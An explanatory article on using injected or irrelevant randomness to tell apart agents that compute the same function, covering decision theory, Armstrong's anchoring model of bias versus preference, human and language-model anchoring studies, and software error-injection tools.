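# Algorithmic noise as a way to separate agents that compute the same function

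## What it means for two agents to compute the same function

An agent is anything that takes in information and produces a choice or an answer, such as a person naming a price, a program sorting a list, or a chess engine picking a move. Two agents compute the same function if they give the same answer to every question, even if they use different steps. Algorithmic noise is randomness in those steps that is unrelated to the question. It can be used to tell such agents apart because its effects can differ when the steps differ.

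The phrase began in work on human preferences. In *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, Armstrong (2018) traced a random number through a simple model of a person pricing goods, to judge whether the number's effect on the price was a mistake or part of what the person wanted. Decision theorists and game theorists separately introduced randomness into their own problems, such as what two identical reasoners should do if each may make a mistake, or how programs that simulate one another can avoid running forever.

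### Same outputs, different steps

One program adds a whole number x to itself, and another multiplies x by 2. Given 7, both return 14, and they agree on every other input too. They compute the same function, because a function in mathematics is a set of pairs, each an input with its output. An agent's function is therefore the full list of inputs and the output it gives for each, regardless of how it produces them. Its algorithm is the steps it takes to get from input to output. A copy of an agent runs the same algorithm, which is a stronger condition than computing the same function, so the multiplying program is not a copy of the adding program.

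Two sorting algorithms show a larger difference. Bubble sort goes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Quicksort picks one item, splits the rest into smaller and larger items, and does the same to each part. Both return the same sorted list, but for 1,000 items in reverse order, bubble sort makes 499,500 comparisons, while quicksort with a randomly chosen dividing item averages about 11,000. *Behavior versus structure*, an essay on the theory of agents, uses both pairs of examples and notes that every computable function has infinitely many algorithms. For a finite set of inputs, one of them is a lookup table, which stores every answer in advance instead of computing it. A lookup table can match an agent's behaviour exactly, but with enough entries it needs a longer program than one that computes the answers, as *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* explains.

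If there are only a few possible inputs, we can check whether two agents compute the same function by trying them all. Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* restates the standard result that the question is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can answer it for every pair of programs. Someone who claims that two agents compute the same function has either proved it for that pair, assumed it for a thought experiment, or extrapolated from a sample of inputs.

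Deciding whether two programs run the same algorithm is even harder, because the concept itself is unclear. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no precise relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. For 48 and 18, the version that uses division produces the remainders 12, 6 and 0, and the last nonzero remainder, 6, is the answer. The version that uses subtraction produces 30, 12, 6 and 6 before it stops. Most mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm", but a programmer who cares about speed would distinguish them. On a very simple machine that divides by repeated subtraction, the difference disappears.

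Small changes to an algorithm also add up. Quicksort may choose its dividing item as the median of three items, or of five, and nobody would call that a new algorithm. But if the sample grows to cover the whole list, finding the median is practically as hard as sorting. Blass and colleagues conclude that whether two algorithms are the same depends on the purpose of the person asking.

*A metric on programs computing the same function* (Doubrovinski, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance. One program turns into another through a chain of rewriting rules, each of which must preserve the function of every program. The distance is the complexity of the most complex rule in the chain that keeps this complexity lowest. It is small when two programs differ only in a variable's name, and can be large when they use fundamentally different methods. For any function defined on infinitely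 many inputs, no algorithm can compute this distance even roughly. So anyone claiming that two agents are copies needs to state a level of description that suits their purpose.

### Who has reason to look inside

Under Armstrong's principle of algorithmic equivalence, two algorithms with the same input-output map count as the same algorithm. This is sensible for a user who only wants a sorted list. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) uses the term "algorithmic equivalence" for a much finer relation, under which some programs that compute the same function in the same number of steps are not equivalent.

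Two agents can compute the same function and still have different preferences. A model of an agent usually combines a reward function, which assigns a number to how much the agent wants each outcome, with a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour, including any biases. A shopper who buys tea every morning may want tea and be good at getting it, but the same purchases also fit a shopper who wants coffee and buys the wrong drink every time. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observing an agent's behaviour cannot resolve this ambiguity, so Armstrong turned to the steps between the agent's inputs and outputs.

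A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that any internal difference worth caring about will show in the outputs if the inputs are varied enough, and asked for a concrete example where it would not. Armstrong conceded the point for clean toy diagrams but expected detection to become much harder in a messy system with many cross connections. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger answer. It compares a network of four noisy units that feed back into one another with a chain in which signals only move forward. When an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two updates later, the two systems give identical probabilities, so no number of such trials can distinguish them. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units takes about four. The result holds for that choice of input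 and reading time.

An agent that wants to know whose choices correlate with its own also has a reason to look inside other agents. This problem comes from decision theory.

### Twins, predictors and three decision theories

In the prisoner's dilemma between twins, two agents who reason alike sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which each agent gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, but the twin will almost certainly make the same choice.

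Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with a predictor in place of the twin. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 (*Causal Decision Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

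| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory evaluates each act by how likely the outcomes are given that the agent performs it, so the act counts as evidence about the world. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The theory therefore recommends taking one box, and by the same reasoning it recommends cooperating with the twin.

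Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it causes. The predictor has already made its prediction, so the choice cannot change what is in the closed box. Whatever probability the agent gives to that box being full, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so the theory recommends taking both. It also recommends defecting against the twin. Its defenders grant that people who take one box end up richer, but reply that the problem rewards irrationality.

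In functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent treats its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and picks the output that would lead to the best result. The agent therefore treats everything that computes the same function as changing with its choice. This includes the twin's choice and also the prediction, because the predictor used an accurate model of the agent. The theory recommends taking one box and cooperating. It differs from evidential decision theory when a correlation does not come from a shared computation. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Standard evidential theory advises against smoking because it is evidence of the lesion. Causal and functional theories give no reason to abstain, since the lesion computes nothing about the agent's choice. However, functional decision theory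 requires the agent to imagine a fixed function returning an output that it does not in fact return, and the theory's proponents acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of how to do this.

Two outputs that must agree because they come from the same computation are logically dependent. In functional decision theory, this relation is called "subjunctive dependence." Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both return 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if their designs differ. If one of them occasionally malfunctions, each display is still evidence of what the other shows, but weaker evidence.

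On this account a shared function is enough for the tie, so the agent can ignore algorithms as long as both parties compute the function without error. LukasM (2019), in *Algorithmic Similarity*, shows what can happen when they don't. Two programs compute the absolute difference of two numbers by finding which is larger and subtracting the smaller from it, but they use different subroutines for the comparison. If one subroutine turns out to have a flaw, the program that contains it fails while the other still works. An agent that has seen another agree with it a hundred times therefore needs to know how much of their implementation they share to judge whether they will still agree on an unfamiliar input or after a fault. LukasM observes that functional decision theory needs to specify which things in the world implement the agent's procedure, but lacks the theory of similarity required to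 do so.

### Levels of knowledge about an agent

An observer can have three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers only the input-output map, which is enough to predict what the agent will do in every situation. White-box knowledge adds the algorithm, but without meaningful labels. It is like having source code in which random strings have replaced the names of all variables and modules. A programmer can see that one module calls another but can't tell from the names what either does. Structured white-box knowledge adds the labels, which identify which module holds beliefs, which holds preferences and which selects actions.

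Full access at one level gives, at least in principle, full knowledge of that level, but not of the next. Many white boxes fit one black box, as the adding and doubling programs do. A preference for simple explanations helps to choose among them, but it helps much less with choosing labels. If two modules both receive observations and both feed the action selector, swapping the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" leaves the diagram as simple as before.

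Even when an observer can see every part of a very small system, several incompatible explanations of what it is doing can remain. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, the function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They had every weight and could test every subset of units. Two different algorithms, each a short sequence of logic gates, passed the standard test perfectly, meaning that changing an intermediate value in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the matching activity in the network. Each algorithm also matched the network in several places.

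### Where noise can enter

Randomness can enter an agent's behaviour through an irrelevant input, an inner step, or the finished output. An example of an irrelevant input is a random number that a person hears just before naming a price, and that pulls the price towards it. Black-box trials can show that the number matters, because the price changes with it, but not which part of the person's valuation it passes through, which is what Armstrong cared about.

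Internal noise is a random error in a step of the computation, before the output is fixed. Suppose the adding program fetches x from memory twice, and one fetch returns a value that is too high by 1. Given 7, it computes 8 + 7 = 15. The doubling program fetches x once, so the same error gives 2 × 8 = 16. The error separates two programs that return the same output for every input when they run without noise. This result again depends on the level of description, because an adding program that fetches x once and adds the stored value to itself would also return 16, so this error would not distinguish it from the doubling program.

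Output noise is a random error in the finished output. Adding 1 to the result of either program gives 15, so an error at this point carries no information about the steps before it. The tremble is a standard model of output noise in economics. In the version from *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023), a person picks the best option with probability α and otherwise picks at random from the whole menu, including the best option. With α = 0.9 and two options, the person picks the better one 0.9 + 0.1/2 = 95% of the time.

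Noise can instead affect the values that a person compares. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) distinguishes this error in utility from error in the response. If the noise in the difference between two utilities follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a person picks the worse option 46% of the time when the true gap is 0.1 and about 0.1% of the time when it is 3. Under the tremble, the error rate is 5% in both cases. An observer who already knows the gaps can therefore infer from the pattern of mistakes where the noise came in, but a single overall error rate is not enough.

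### Private and shared randomness

With more than one agent, it also matters who receives the random numbers. Randomness can be private to one agent or shared, so that all agents receive the same numbers. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, define this distinction precisely for program games, in which each player submits a program that reads the other players' source code and then acts. In one version, every program receives two infinite sequences of random numbers between 0 and 1, one shared by all players and one private. In the other, each program receives only its private sequence.

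Suppose two copies would both cooperate, but each flips its choice whenever its random number falls below 0.1. If they share one number, they flip together or not at all, so their choices always match. If each has a private number, their choices match when neither flips or both do, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Each agent's error rate is 0.1 in both cases, and only how often they agree differs.

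In this set-up the programs are deterministic, and the random numbers are part of their input. Two copies that draw different private numbers have received different inputs, so they can act differently while still computing the same function.

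## Tracing a random input to tell a bias from a preference

In psychology, anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant number, called an anchor, on a price. Most people regard the effect as a mistake, but a buyer who enjoys naming figures close to ones heard recently could name the same prices without making a mistake. Armstrong traced the anchor to tell a buyer with this preference from a biased one.

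### The procedure

Armstrong explained the idea through a single example. As a list of steps, it comes to this:

1. Choose an input that is random and irrelevant to the question, such as a number from a spinning wheel.
2. Divide the algorithm into modules, using its source code, a diagram of its parts, a brain scan or something similar.
3. Name each module by what it does in other situations.
4. Vary the random input, keep everything else fixed, and see which module the input enters.
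5. Ask whether the input could have any bearing on what that module works out. If it could not, count its effect as error. If it could, the effect may be part of what the agent values.

Randomness matters in step 1 because it ensures that the input's influence isn't a sensible inference. A buyer who offers more for a wine after seeing a high price on the next bottle may be reasonably inferring something about the wine, but a number from a wheel carries no information about wine.

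Swapping two of the labels in step 3 can reverse the verdict, so the observer has to justify each label by how the module behaves elsewhere. If a module retrieves memories of similar objects whatever the buyer is looking at, it is reasonable to call it a comparison module. If another module's output falls when the buyer already owns the object, it probably measures need. Armstrong compared this to the reverse of symbol grounding, the problem of connecting the symbols inside a system to things in the world. Here the observer already knows the things in the world and what the agent does, and looks for the matching parts inside the agent.

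### One price, four diagrams

Armstrong's imaginary buyer sees an object, hears a random whole number n between 0 and 99, and says how much to pay for the object. Three modules assess the object: Need tracks how much the buyer needs it, Emo tracks the buyer's feeling on seeing it, and Sim compares it with similar objects. Each module outputs one number, and the mean of the three is the valuation V. The price gives V a weight of 3/4 and n a weight of 1/4:

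price = 3/4 × V + 1/4 × n = (Need + Emo + Sim + n) / 4

Suppose the modules output 20, 30 and 40, so V is 30. The price is (90 + 10)/4 = $25 if the buyer hears 10, and (90 + 90)/4 = $45 if the buyer hears 90. The order of addition doesn't change a sum, so the price is the same whether n is added to the output of Need, Emo or Sim, or only to the final total. The table gives each module's output for n = 10 and then for n = 90.

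| Where n joins | Need | Emo | Sim | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 30, then 110 | 30 | 40 | $25, then $45 |
| Emo | 20 | 40, then 120 | 40 | $25, then $45 |
| Sim | 20 | 30 | 50, then 130 | $25, then $45 |
| Final total | 20 | 30 | 40 | $25, then $45 |

An observer who sees only the prices cannot tell these four buyers apart. Trying other objects and numbers would not help, because the same formula always gives all four prices. The module outputs differ, but the observer needs to see them at more than one value of n. Outputs of 30, 30 and 40 at n = 10 could mean that Need is 20 with 10 added, or that Need is 30. Changing n from 10 to 90 shows which is true, because only the output that n enters rises by 80.

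Armstrong drew four diagrams of such a buyer, labelled a to d. In diagrams a and b, the number goes straight into Sim and Need. A random number has no bearing on how much the buyer needs a keyboard or what similar keyboards are worth, so Armstrong counted its contribution as error and anchoring as a bias. In diagram d, the number goes into Emo. Something heard a moment ago can affect a person's feelings, as a scream certainly would, so it is at least superficially plausible that the buyer takes pleasure in naming a nearby price. Armstrong took this as weak support for the view that anchoring is not a bias in this buyer. Armstrong judged that diagram c favours neither view. The procedure also gives no verdict for the bottom row of the table, because the number bypasses all three modules and their names don't indicate what its influence means.

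Hearing a random number can change a buyer's feelings, but it cannot change the facts that Need and Sim are supposed to track, so the number is not as irrelevant to feelings as it is to needs. A commenter asked whether this amounts to treating Emo as the buyer's true utility. Armstrong said no, since Emo stands only for short-term feelings. A buyer may well have a feeling and prefer not to act on it.

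If the observer decides that n is noise, they trim it out by assigning its effect to the planner and leaving it out of the reward. They can recover the valuation from the price as V = (4 × price − n)/3. A price of $25 after hearing 10 gives (100 − 10)/3 = 30, and a price of $45 after hearing 90 gives (180 − 90)/3 = 30. Deleting n from the total but still dividing by 4 would give $22.50, the price the buyer would offer after hearing 0. If the observer instead decides that n is part of what the buyer values, there is nothing to trim, and $25 and $45 are both correct prices.

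It is harder to tell a bias from a preference when the random number n enters several modules. If half of n is added to Need's output and half to Emo's, raising n from 10 to 90 adds 40 to each output, and the price still rises from $25 to $45. Each module accounts for $10 of that rise. An observer could count $10 as error and $10 as possible preference, but Armstrong gave no rule for such mixtures.

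### Anchoring in people

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), ran the experiment on which Armstrong based the imaginary buyer. They showed 55 MBA students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball, wine and chocolates, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. A random device decided which answer would count, and the students knew they might have to buy something. If the second answer counted, a student would buy the product only if a randomly drawn price fell below their stated maximum, and would pay the drawn price, which gave them a reason to state their maximum honestly.

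Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. For the chocolates, the averages were about $21 and $10. Yet the students largely agreed on which products were better, and more than 95% valued the keyboard above the trackball. Ariely and colleagues concluded that people can price goods in a consistent order without a stable idea of what any of them is worth.

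These figures allow a rough check on Armstrong's formula. If the digits ran evenly from 0 to 99, the average number in the top fifth was about 80 higher than in the bottom fifth, so a weight of 1/4 would raise the price by about $20. The actual rises ranged from $11 for the chocolates to $40 for the keyboard and averaged about $22. The formula fits the differences between products less well, because it adds the same amount to every price. The gap between the keyboard and the trackball should therefore stay constant, but it grew from about $7 in the bottom fifth to $29 in the top fifth.

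Ariely and colleagues also found anchoring where people had no shop prices to remember. They played an unpleasant high-pitched tone to 132 people at MIT, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. They then asked everyone for the lowest payment they would accept to hear tones of various lengths. The averages were about 40 cents in the 10-cent group, 60 cents in the 50-cent group, and 44 cents among people who had heard no figure. Everyone had heard the tone before naming a payment, so they did not need the figure to judge how unpleasant it was.

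Attempts to repeat the experiment with consumer goods have had mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, had UCLA students draw a random number on a computer before pricing similar goods, as sellers in one experiment and as buyers in another. They found very weak effects for goods and none for lotteries. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, found anchoring, but less than in the original experiment. Some of their students used social security digits, and others drew a card from a deck numbered 0 to 99. The table compares average prices in the top and bottom fifths of the random numbers. Each range covers six products.

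| Participants | Source of the number | Top fifth divided by bottom fifth | Correlation between number and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 MBA students, buying | Social security digits | 2.2 to 3.5 | 0.32 to 0.52 |
| 79 UCLA students, selling | Computer | 1.1 to 2.9 | −0.11 to 0.21 |
| 78 UCLA students, buying | Computer | 0.7 to 1.4 | About 0 |
| 116 students, buying | Digits or cards | 1.3 to 1.9 | 0.12 to 0.41 |
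| 82 students, buying | Cards | 1.3 to 2.2 | 0.13 to 0.46 |

Some people do not regard social security digits as random, which may explain the disagreement. Yoon and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which 34% and 15% of participants considered such digits informative. For those people, the effect would come from a false belief about the digits, and a number they knew was meaningless might not have affected them. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because among the students who drew a card, each extra dollar on the card added about 21 cents to their average offer, and social security digits had no stronger effect. Yoon and colleagues also varied how they recruited students and whether they described the task as a class exercise or an experiment, and neither made a detectable difference.

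Anchoring is much better established for questions of fact, such as the length of the Mississippi. Yoon and colleagues report that a replication using such questions across 36 samples found stronger effects than the original research. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, finds a large effect overall, but a smaller one or none when the anchor is a random number or when participants have incentives to answer carefully. So it is still unclear how much a truly random number changes what people will pay for familiar goods.

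This matters for step 1 of the procedure, because the inputs that would best distinguish a bias from a preference may also have the smallest effects. Raising n from 10 to 90 changes the price by $20 if the weight is 1/4, but by only $1.60 if the weight is 0.02. In the first study by Yoon and colleagues, keyboard offers within a single fifth had standard deviations of $13 to $32, so a difference of $1.60 between groups of about 25 people would be too small to detect, and an observer would have no effect to trace. Yoon and colleagues also found stronger anchoring when the anchors covered more of the range that people would plausibly pay, so numbers between 1,000 and 2,000 would be a poor choice for a box of chocolates.

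Two leading explanations of anchoring differ on where the number enters. In one, people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a plausible price. A buyer who finds anything from $10 to $50 plausible would come down from 90 to $50, or go up from 5 to $10. The number would then act at the last step, as in the bottom row of the first table, and tracing its route would not show whether its effect is a bias or a preference.

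The other account is that considering an anchor brings to mind information that fits it. Yoon and colleagues describe an experiment in which people first considered a high or a low figure for the average price of a German car. After the high figure, they responded faster to words such as "Mercedes" than to words such as "Golf", and after the low figure the pattern reversed. This suggests that the number affects which similar objects people remember. In Armstrong's model, the number would then enter Sim, so the procedure would count its effect as error. However, these people were estimating a market price, and the number might influence people in a different way when they decide what they themselves would pay.

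### Digits, rude vendors and bad chocolate

Whether people call an influence a bias also depends on the kind of anchor. Armstrong's *Three anchorings* (2018) compares three details that could change how much people offer for chocolates. The first is the buyer's social security digits, and almost everyone agrees that their influence is a bias. The second is the vendor's manners. People would presumably pay a very rude vendor less than a polite one for the same chocolates. Armstrong expected disagreement about whether this is a bias, since there are arguments for taking rudeness into account in a social situation. The third is flavour. People would pay more for delicious chocolates than for disgusting ones, and hardly anyone would call that a bias.

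A record of details and prices would look the same in all three cases, because in each one a detail changes and the price changes with it. Module names help tell some of the cases apart. Flavour obviously affects how much a buyer will enjoy the chocolates, while social security digits do not. The names help less with the rude vendor. Even if we could see that the rudeness entered Emo and lowered the offer by $5, people could accept that finding and still disagree about whether the buyer was being unreasonable. Armstrong based the verdicts on how widely people agree about when someone is being irrational, and took this agreement as a sign that people use similar internal models of one another.

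Armstrong's *Anchoring vs taste* (2019) uses such a model to separate the effect of a random number from the effect of a flavour. An agent watches a film in which someone spins a wheel to decide what to pay for a chocolate bar, and the wheel lands on either £0.01 or £100. The agent offers £1 after seeing the low figure and £3 after seeing the high one. In another film, someone bites into the bar and reveals whether it contains nuts. The agent offers £1 if it doesn't and £3 if it does.

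Inside the agent, a modeller lists the facts that seem important and passes them to an assessor, which returns a price. The assessor also receives the film directly, so the film can affect the price even if the modeller passes on nothing about it. After the film with the wheel, the modeller passes on only the question of what the bar is worth. After the film with the nuts, it also passes on whether the bar contains nuts. Armstrong then assumes that anything the modeller leaves out is irrelevant to the agent's reward. Under that assumption, the wheel's influence on the price is a bias, while the influence of the nuts is probably a preference.

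A second agent can make exactly the same offers with the two roles reversed. Its modeller passes on the wheel's price but leaves out the nuts, so under the same assumption it has a preference about the wheel and a bias about nuts. Armstrong accepted that conclusion but would not call such an agent human. This version of the procedure checks whether the agent's own picture of the situation includes the input, and does not need a module for emotions. The idea is related to Armstrong's follow-up, which gave the imaginary buyer a model of itself.

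### Could enough outside tests replace the look inside?

The commenter who objected that varied inputs would expose any important difference did not name such an input, but we can construct one for the imaginary buyer. Suppose a sedative halves the output of Emo. If n enters Need, a sedated buyer offers $21.25 after hearing 10 and $41.25 after hearing 90. If n enters Emo, the offers are $20 and $30. The anchor moves the price by $20 in the first buyer and $10 in the second, so an observer can tell them apart without looking inside. The two buyers therefore compute the same function only if the sedative is not counted as an input.

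A small change to the example supports Armstrong's reply that cross connections make such differences much harder to detect. Ann's modules output 20, 30 and 40 before n enters, half of n goes to Need and half to Emo, and the sedative halves her Emo output. Bob's modules output 10, 60 and 20, all of n goes to Emo, and the sedative reduces his Emo output by a quarter. Without the sedative, both offer (90 + n)/4. With it, both offer (75 + 0.75n)/4, which is about $20.63 after hearing 10 and $35.63 after hearing 90, so the observer can no longer use the sedative to detect that part of the number goes through Ann's Need module. To tell Ann from Bob, the observer needs another kind of test or has to know how strongly the drug acts on each of them, which is already knowledge of their internal workings.

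Armstrong's *Toy model of preference bias and extra information* gives a longer answer to the objection. A bidder at an auction values milk chocolate at €40 and dark chocolate at €30. Before each sale the announcer mentions either 60 or 0, and anchoring bias moves the bid €10 toward that number, so the bidder offers €50 or €30 for milk chocolate. A second bidder has no anchoring bias but makes the same bids, because naming a price close to a recently heard number gives satisfaction worth €10.

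Letting the bidders choose the announcer's number separates them only if we already make some assumptions about them. The one who enjoys naming nearby numbers would choose 0, to get that satisfaction from a low bid. The biased one would choose their own valuation to cancel the bias, or a random number if unaware of it. But an observer can still describe a bidder who behaves like the biased one as unbiased, by adding a reward for naming their true valuation whenever someone lets them choose the number. Armstrong argues that this extra reward seems contrived only because we already assume a good deal about people, such as that they want more money and are fairly efficient at getting it. Armstrong calls this limit on what we can learn from behaviour a no-free-lunch theorem.

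The commenter also wondered whether the four diagrams seem different only because we expect them to produce different behaviour in some situation. If they never did, there would be no reason to care about the difference. Armstrong replied that an algorithm could contain an entire self-contained world, which the principle of algorithmic equivalence would make irrelevant. This is a good reason to reject the principle as a general rule, at least for anyone who thinks events in such a world could matter. It does not establish that the route a number takes through a buyer's mind also matters.

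Armstrong's practical argument is stronger. The aim was to learn more from behaviour, brain structure and brain scans together than from behaviour alone. An AI that could analyse what a person would do in every possible situation might gain nothing from the scans, but any real observer sees only a small sample of situations, so the scans could help. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* also suggests watching for regret and surprise, which show that an outcome did not match what the person expected. An observer can see these without looking inside the brain, but still has to decide which behaviour counts as regret.

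Language models are a useful test of how well the tracing works in a messy system, because researchers can read every internal value and the models also show anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt influences the answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) treats a model as a network of connected components and looks for the parts that carry this influence. Connections between components account for the effect more faithfully than individual components do, and the important pathways vary between model families. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) used activation patching, in which researchers copy an internal value from one run of a model into another and see how the output changes. The parts of the prompt related to the anchor mattered less than the researchers had first inferred.

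These results make steps 3 and 4 harder. In Armstrong's diagrams, the number enters a module whose role the observer can name. In a language model, the observer may find that the number affects the answer through many components, none with a role as clear as measuring need or comparing similar objects. The observer could then predict how the number will change the answer but have no basis for calling that change an error or a preference.

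## Injecting errors into the steps of a computation

An observer with access to the steps of an agent's computation can add random errors to them and measure how the outputs spread. Unlike tracing a random number, this method doesn't require that the number already reach the agent or that the observer can name the modules it passes through. Without module names, the observer cannot tell a bias from a preference, but can still show that two agents with identical outputs compute them differently.

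### Comparing the spread of outputs

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose which steps to disturb. Both agents should have steps of that kind, such as reading the input from memory.
2. Choose the error, for example a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Give both agents the same input and run each of them many times, with fresh errors in every run.
4. Compare how widely the outputs spread. If the difference is larger than chance would produce, the agents use different steps.

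When x = 7, the adding program from before reads x twice, with independent errors e₁ and e₂, and returns 14 + e₁ + e₂. The doubling program reads x once, with error e, and returns 14 + 2e. The variances of independent errors add, but doubling an error multiplies its variance by 4. If we instead add the error to the result of the last operation, both programs return 14 + e.

| Where the error goes | Output variance, x + x | Output variance, 2x |
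|---|---|---|
| Each reading of x | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2² × 1 = 4 |
| Result of the last operation | 1 | 1 |

The test distinguishes programs by how many times they read x, not by whether they add or multiply, so an adding program that reads x only once would also have a variance of 4.

We can estimate how many runs the comparison needs. With n runs and normally distributed errors, the natural logarithm of the estimated variance has a standard error of about √(2/(n − 1)), which is 0.20 for 50 runs. The logarithms of 2 and 4 differ by 0.69, so an observer who knows that the variance is either 2 or 4 will pick the wrong one about one time in 20 after 50 runs. If the observer has to estimate both variances, the difference is 2.4 standard errors with 50 runs of each program and 3.4 with 100.

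The test can be much faster if each error is either +1 or −1 with equal probability, which also gives a variance of 1. The doubling program then returns 12 or 16 but never 14, while the adding program returns 14 in the half of its runs where its two errors cancel. A single 14 therefore identifies the adding program, which has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing no 14 in ten runs.

The size of the errors matters less for these two programs, because one program's variance is always twice the other's, unless the programs round their outputs to whole numbers. With rounding, errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 would change the doubling program's answer in about 1.2% of runs and the adding program's in about 0.04%, so 50 runs would probably show no difference between them.

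Engineers use this method to check numerical software. Computers round the result of most calculations with fractions, and the small rounding errors can build up. *Verificarlo* (Denis, de Oliveira Castro and Petit, 2015) presents a tool that adds random errors of about that size to every such operation. The tool can add them to an operation's inputs, its result, or both.

One test compares two ways of adding up a long list. The naive method adds each number to a running total. Kahan's method also keeps track of what each addition lost to rounding and corrects for it at the next step. In exact arithmetic the correction is always zero, so both methods compute the same function. With random errors injected into the results of operations, Kahan's method kept about 7.3 reliable digits for a list of 100,000 numbers and the naive method kept 5.8, so the naive method's outputs spread about 30 times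 as widely.

For this test, Denis and colleagues had written only Kahan's method. The naive version came from the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. When told to optimise aggressively, it removed Kahan's correction as redundant. An older tool that added its errors to the source code reported 7.3 digits for both versions, because the program it disturbed was no longer the one the computer would normally run.

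### Errors that never reach the output

Redundancy can hide injected errors. Suppose a step goes wrong with probability 0.01. If a program runs three copies of the step with independent errors and takes a majority vote, the vote is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong. The probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003.

Taking a majority vote among copies of a program makes it harder to tell from the errors how the program computes its answer. Suppose each reading of x is too high by 1 with probability 0.01. In 10,000 runs, the adding program gives about 200 wrong answers and the doubling program about 100. If each program instead takes a majority vote among three copies of itself, the wrong answers fall to about 12 and 3. The difference is easy to see again if the error rate is raised to 0.2, where the vote is wrong in about 30% of runs for the adding program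 and 10% for the doubling program. But errors that frequent also push both programs further from their normal operation.

Many programs can produce correct output despite an error, even without deliberate redundancy. In *Correctness Attraction*, Danglot, Preux and colleagues (2016) ran ten Java programs, including quicksort, a sudoku solver and an encryption program, and once in each run added 1 to an integer or flipped a true-or-false value. Of 2,917,701 such runs, 67.76% still gave a correct output.

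Whether an error changes the output can depend on the input. Danglot and colleagues illustrate this with a short loop that counts down from a starting number, discards the last two binary digits of the counter each time, and merges what is left into a total. Adding 1 to the counter changed the final answer in only 5 of 4,950 runs. Those runs started from 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63, each one less than a power of 2. An observer who tried only 8 would have concluded that the error had no effect.

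A step is more likely to hide an error if it discards a lot of information. According to *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018), Clark and Hierons call this loss "squeeziness" and measure it as the information in a step's input minus the information in its output. Suppose a step receives a whole number from 0 to 7, all equally likely, and outputs only whether it is even or odd. The input carries 3 bits and the output 1 bit, so the squeeziness is 2 bits. An error of 2 in the number never changes the output, but an error of 1 always does. Clark and Hierons found a strong correlation between squeeziness and how often errors disappeared.

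The rate at which errors disappear varies too widely between studies to give a typical figure. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) lists results ranging from 78% of 12 real faults in C programs to none of the 386 real Java faults in its own analysis. The Java study checked the outputs of small units of code, which probably left fewer later steps where an error could disappear.

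If the outputs do not change, the observer cannot tell from them whether the agent corrected the error, the error hit a step that does not affect the output, or the injection failed. Recording the step's value immediately after the injection shows whether the injection worked. Disturbing two or three copies of a step at once can reveal that the agent corrects errors by majority vote.

### Misleading matches and misleading differences

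Injecting errors cannot separate some programs, however many runs the observer makes. If two programs differ only in the names of their variables, the same error at the same step has the same effect in both. Swapping two units in a neural network, along with their connections, also changes only the labels. This is a failure only if the observer wants to count such programs as different algorithms.

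Unequal noise in the two agents can also create or hide a difference between them. If each reading in the adding program has an error variance of 2 instead of 1, its output variance is 4, the same as the doubling program's. So the observer has to know how large the errors are in each agent. This is easy with software but much harder with brains or electronic circuits, where some noise is already present.

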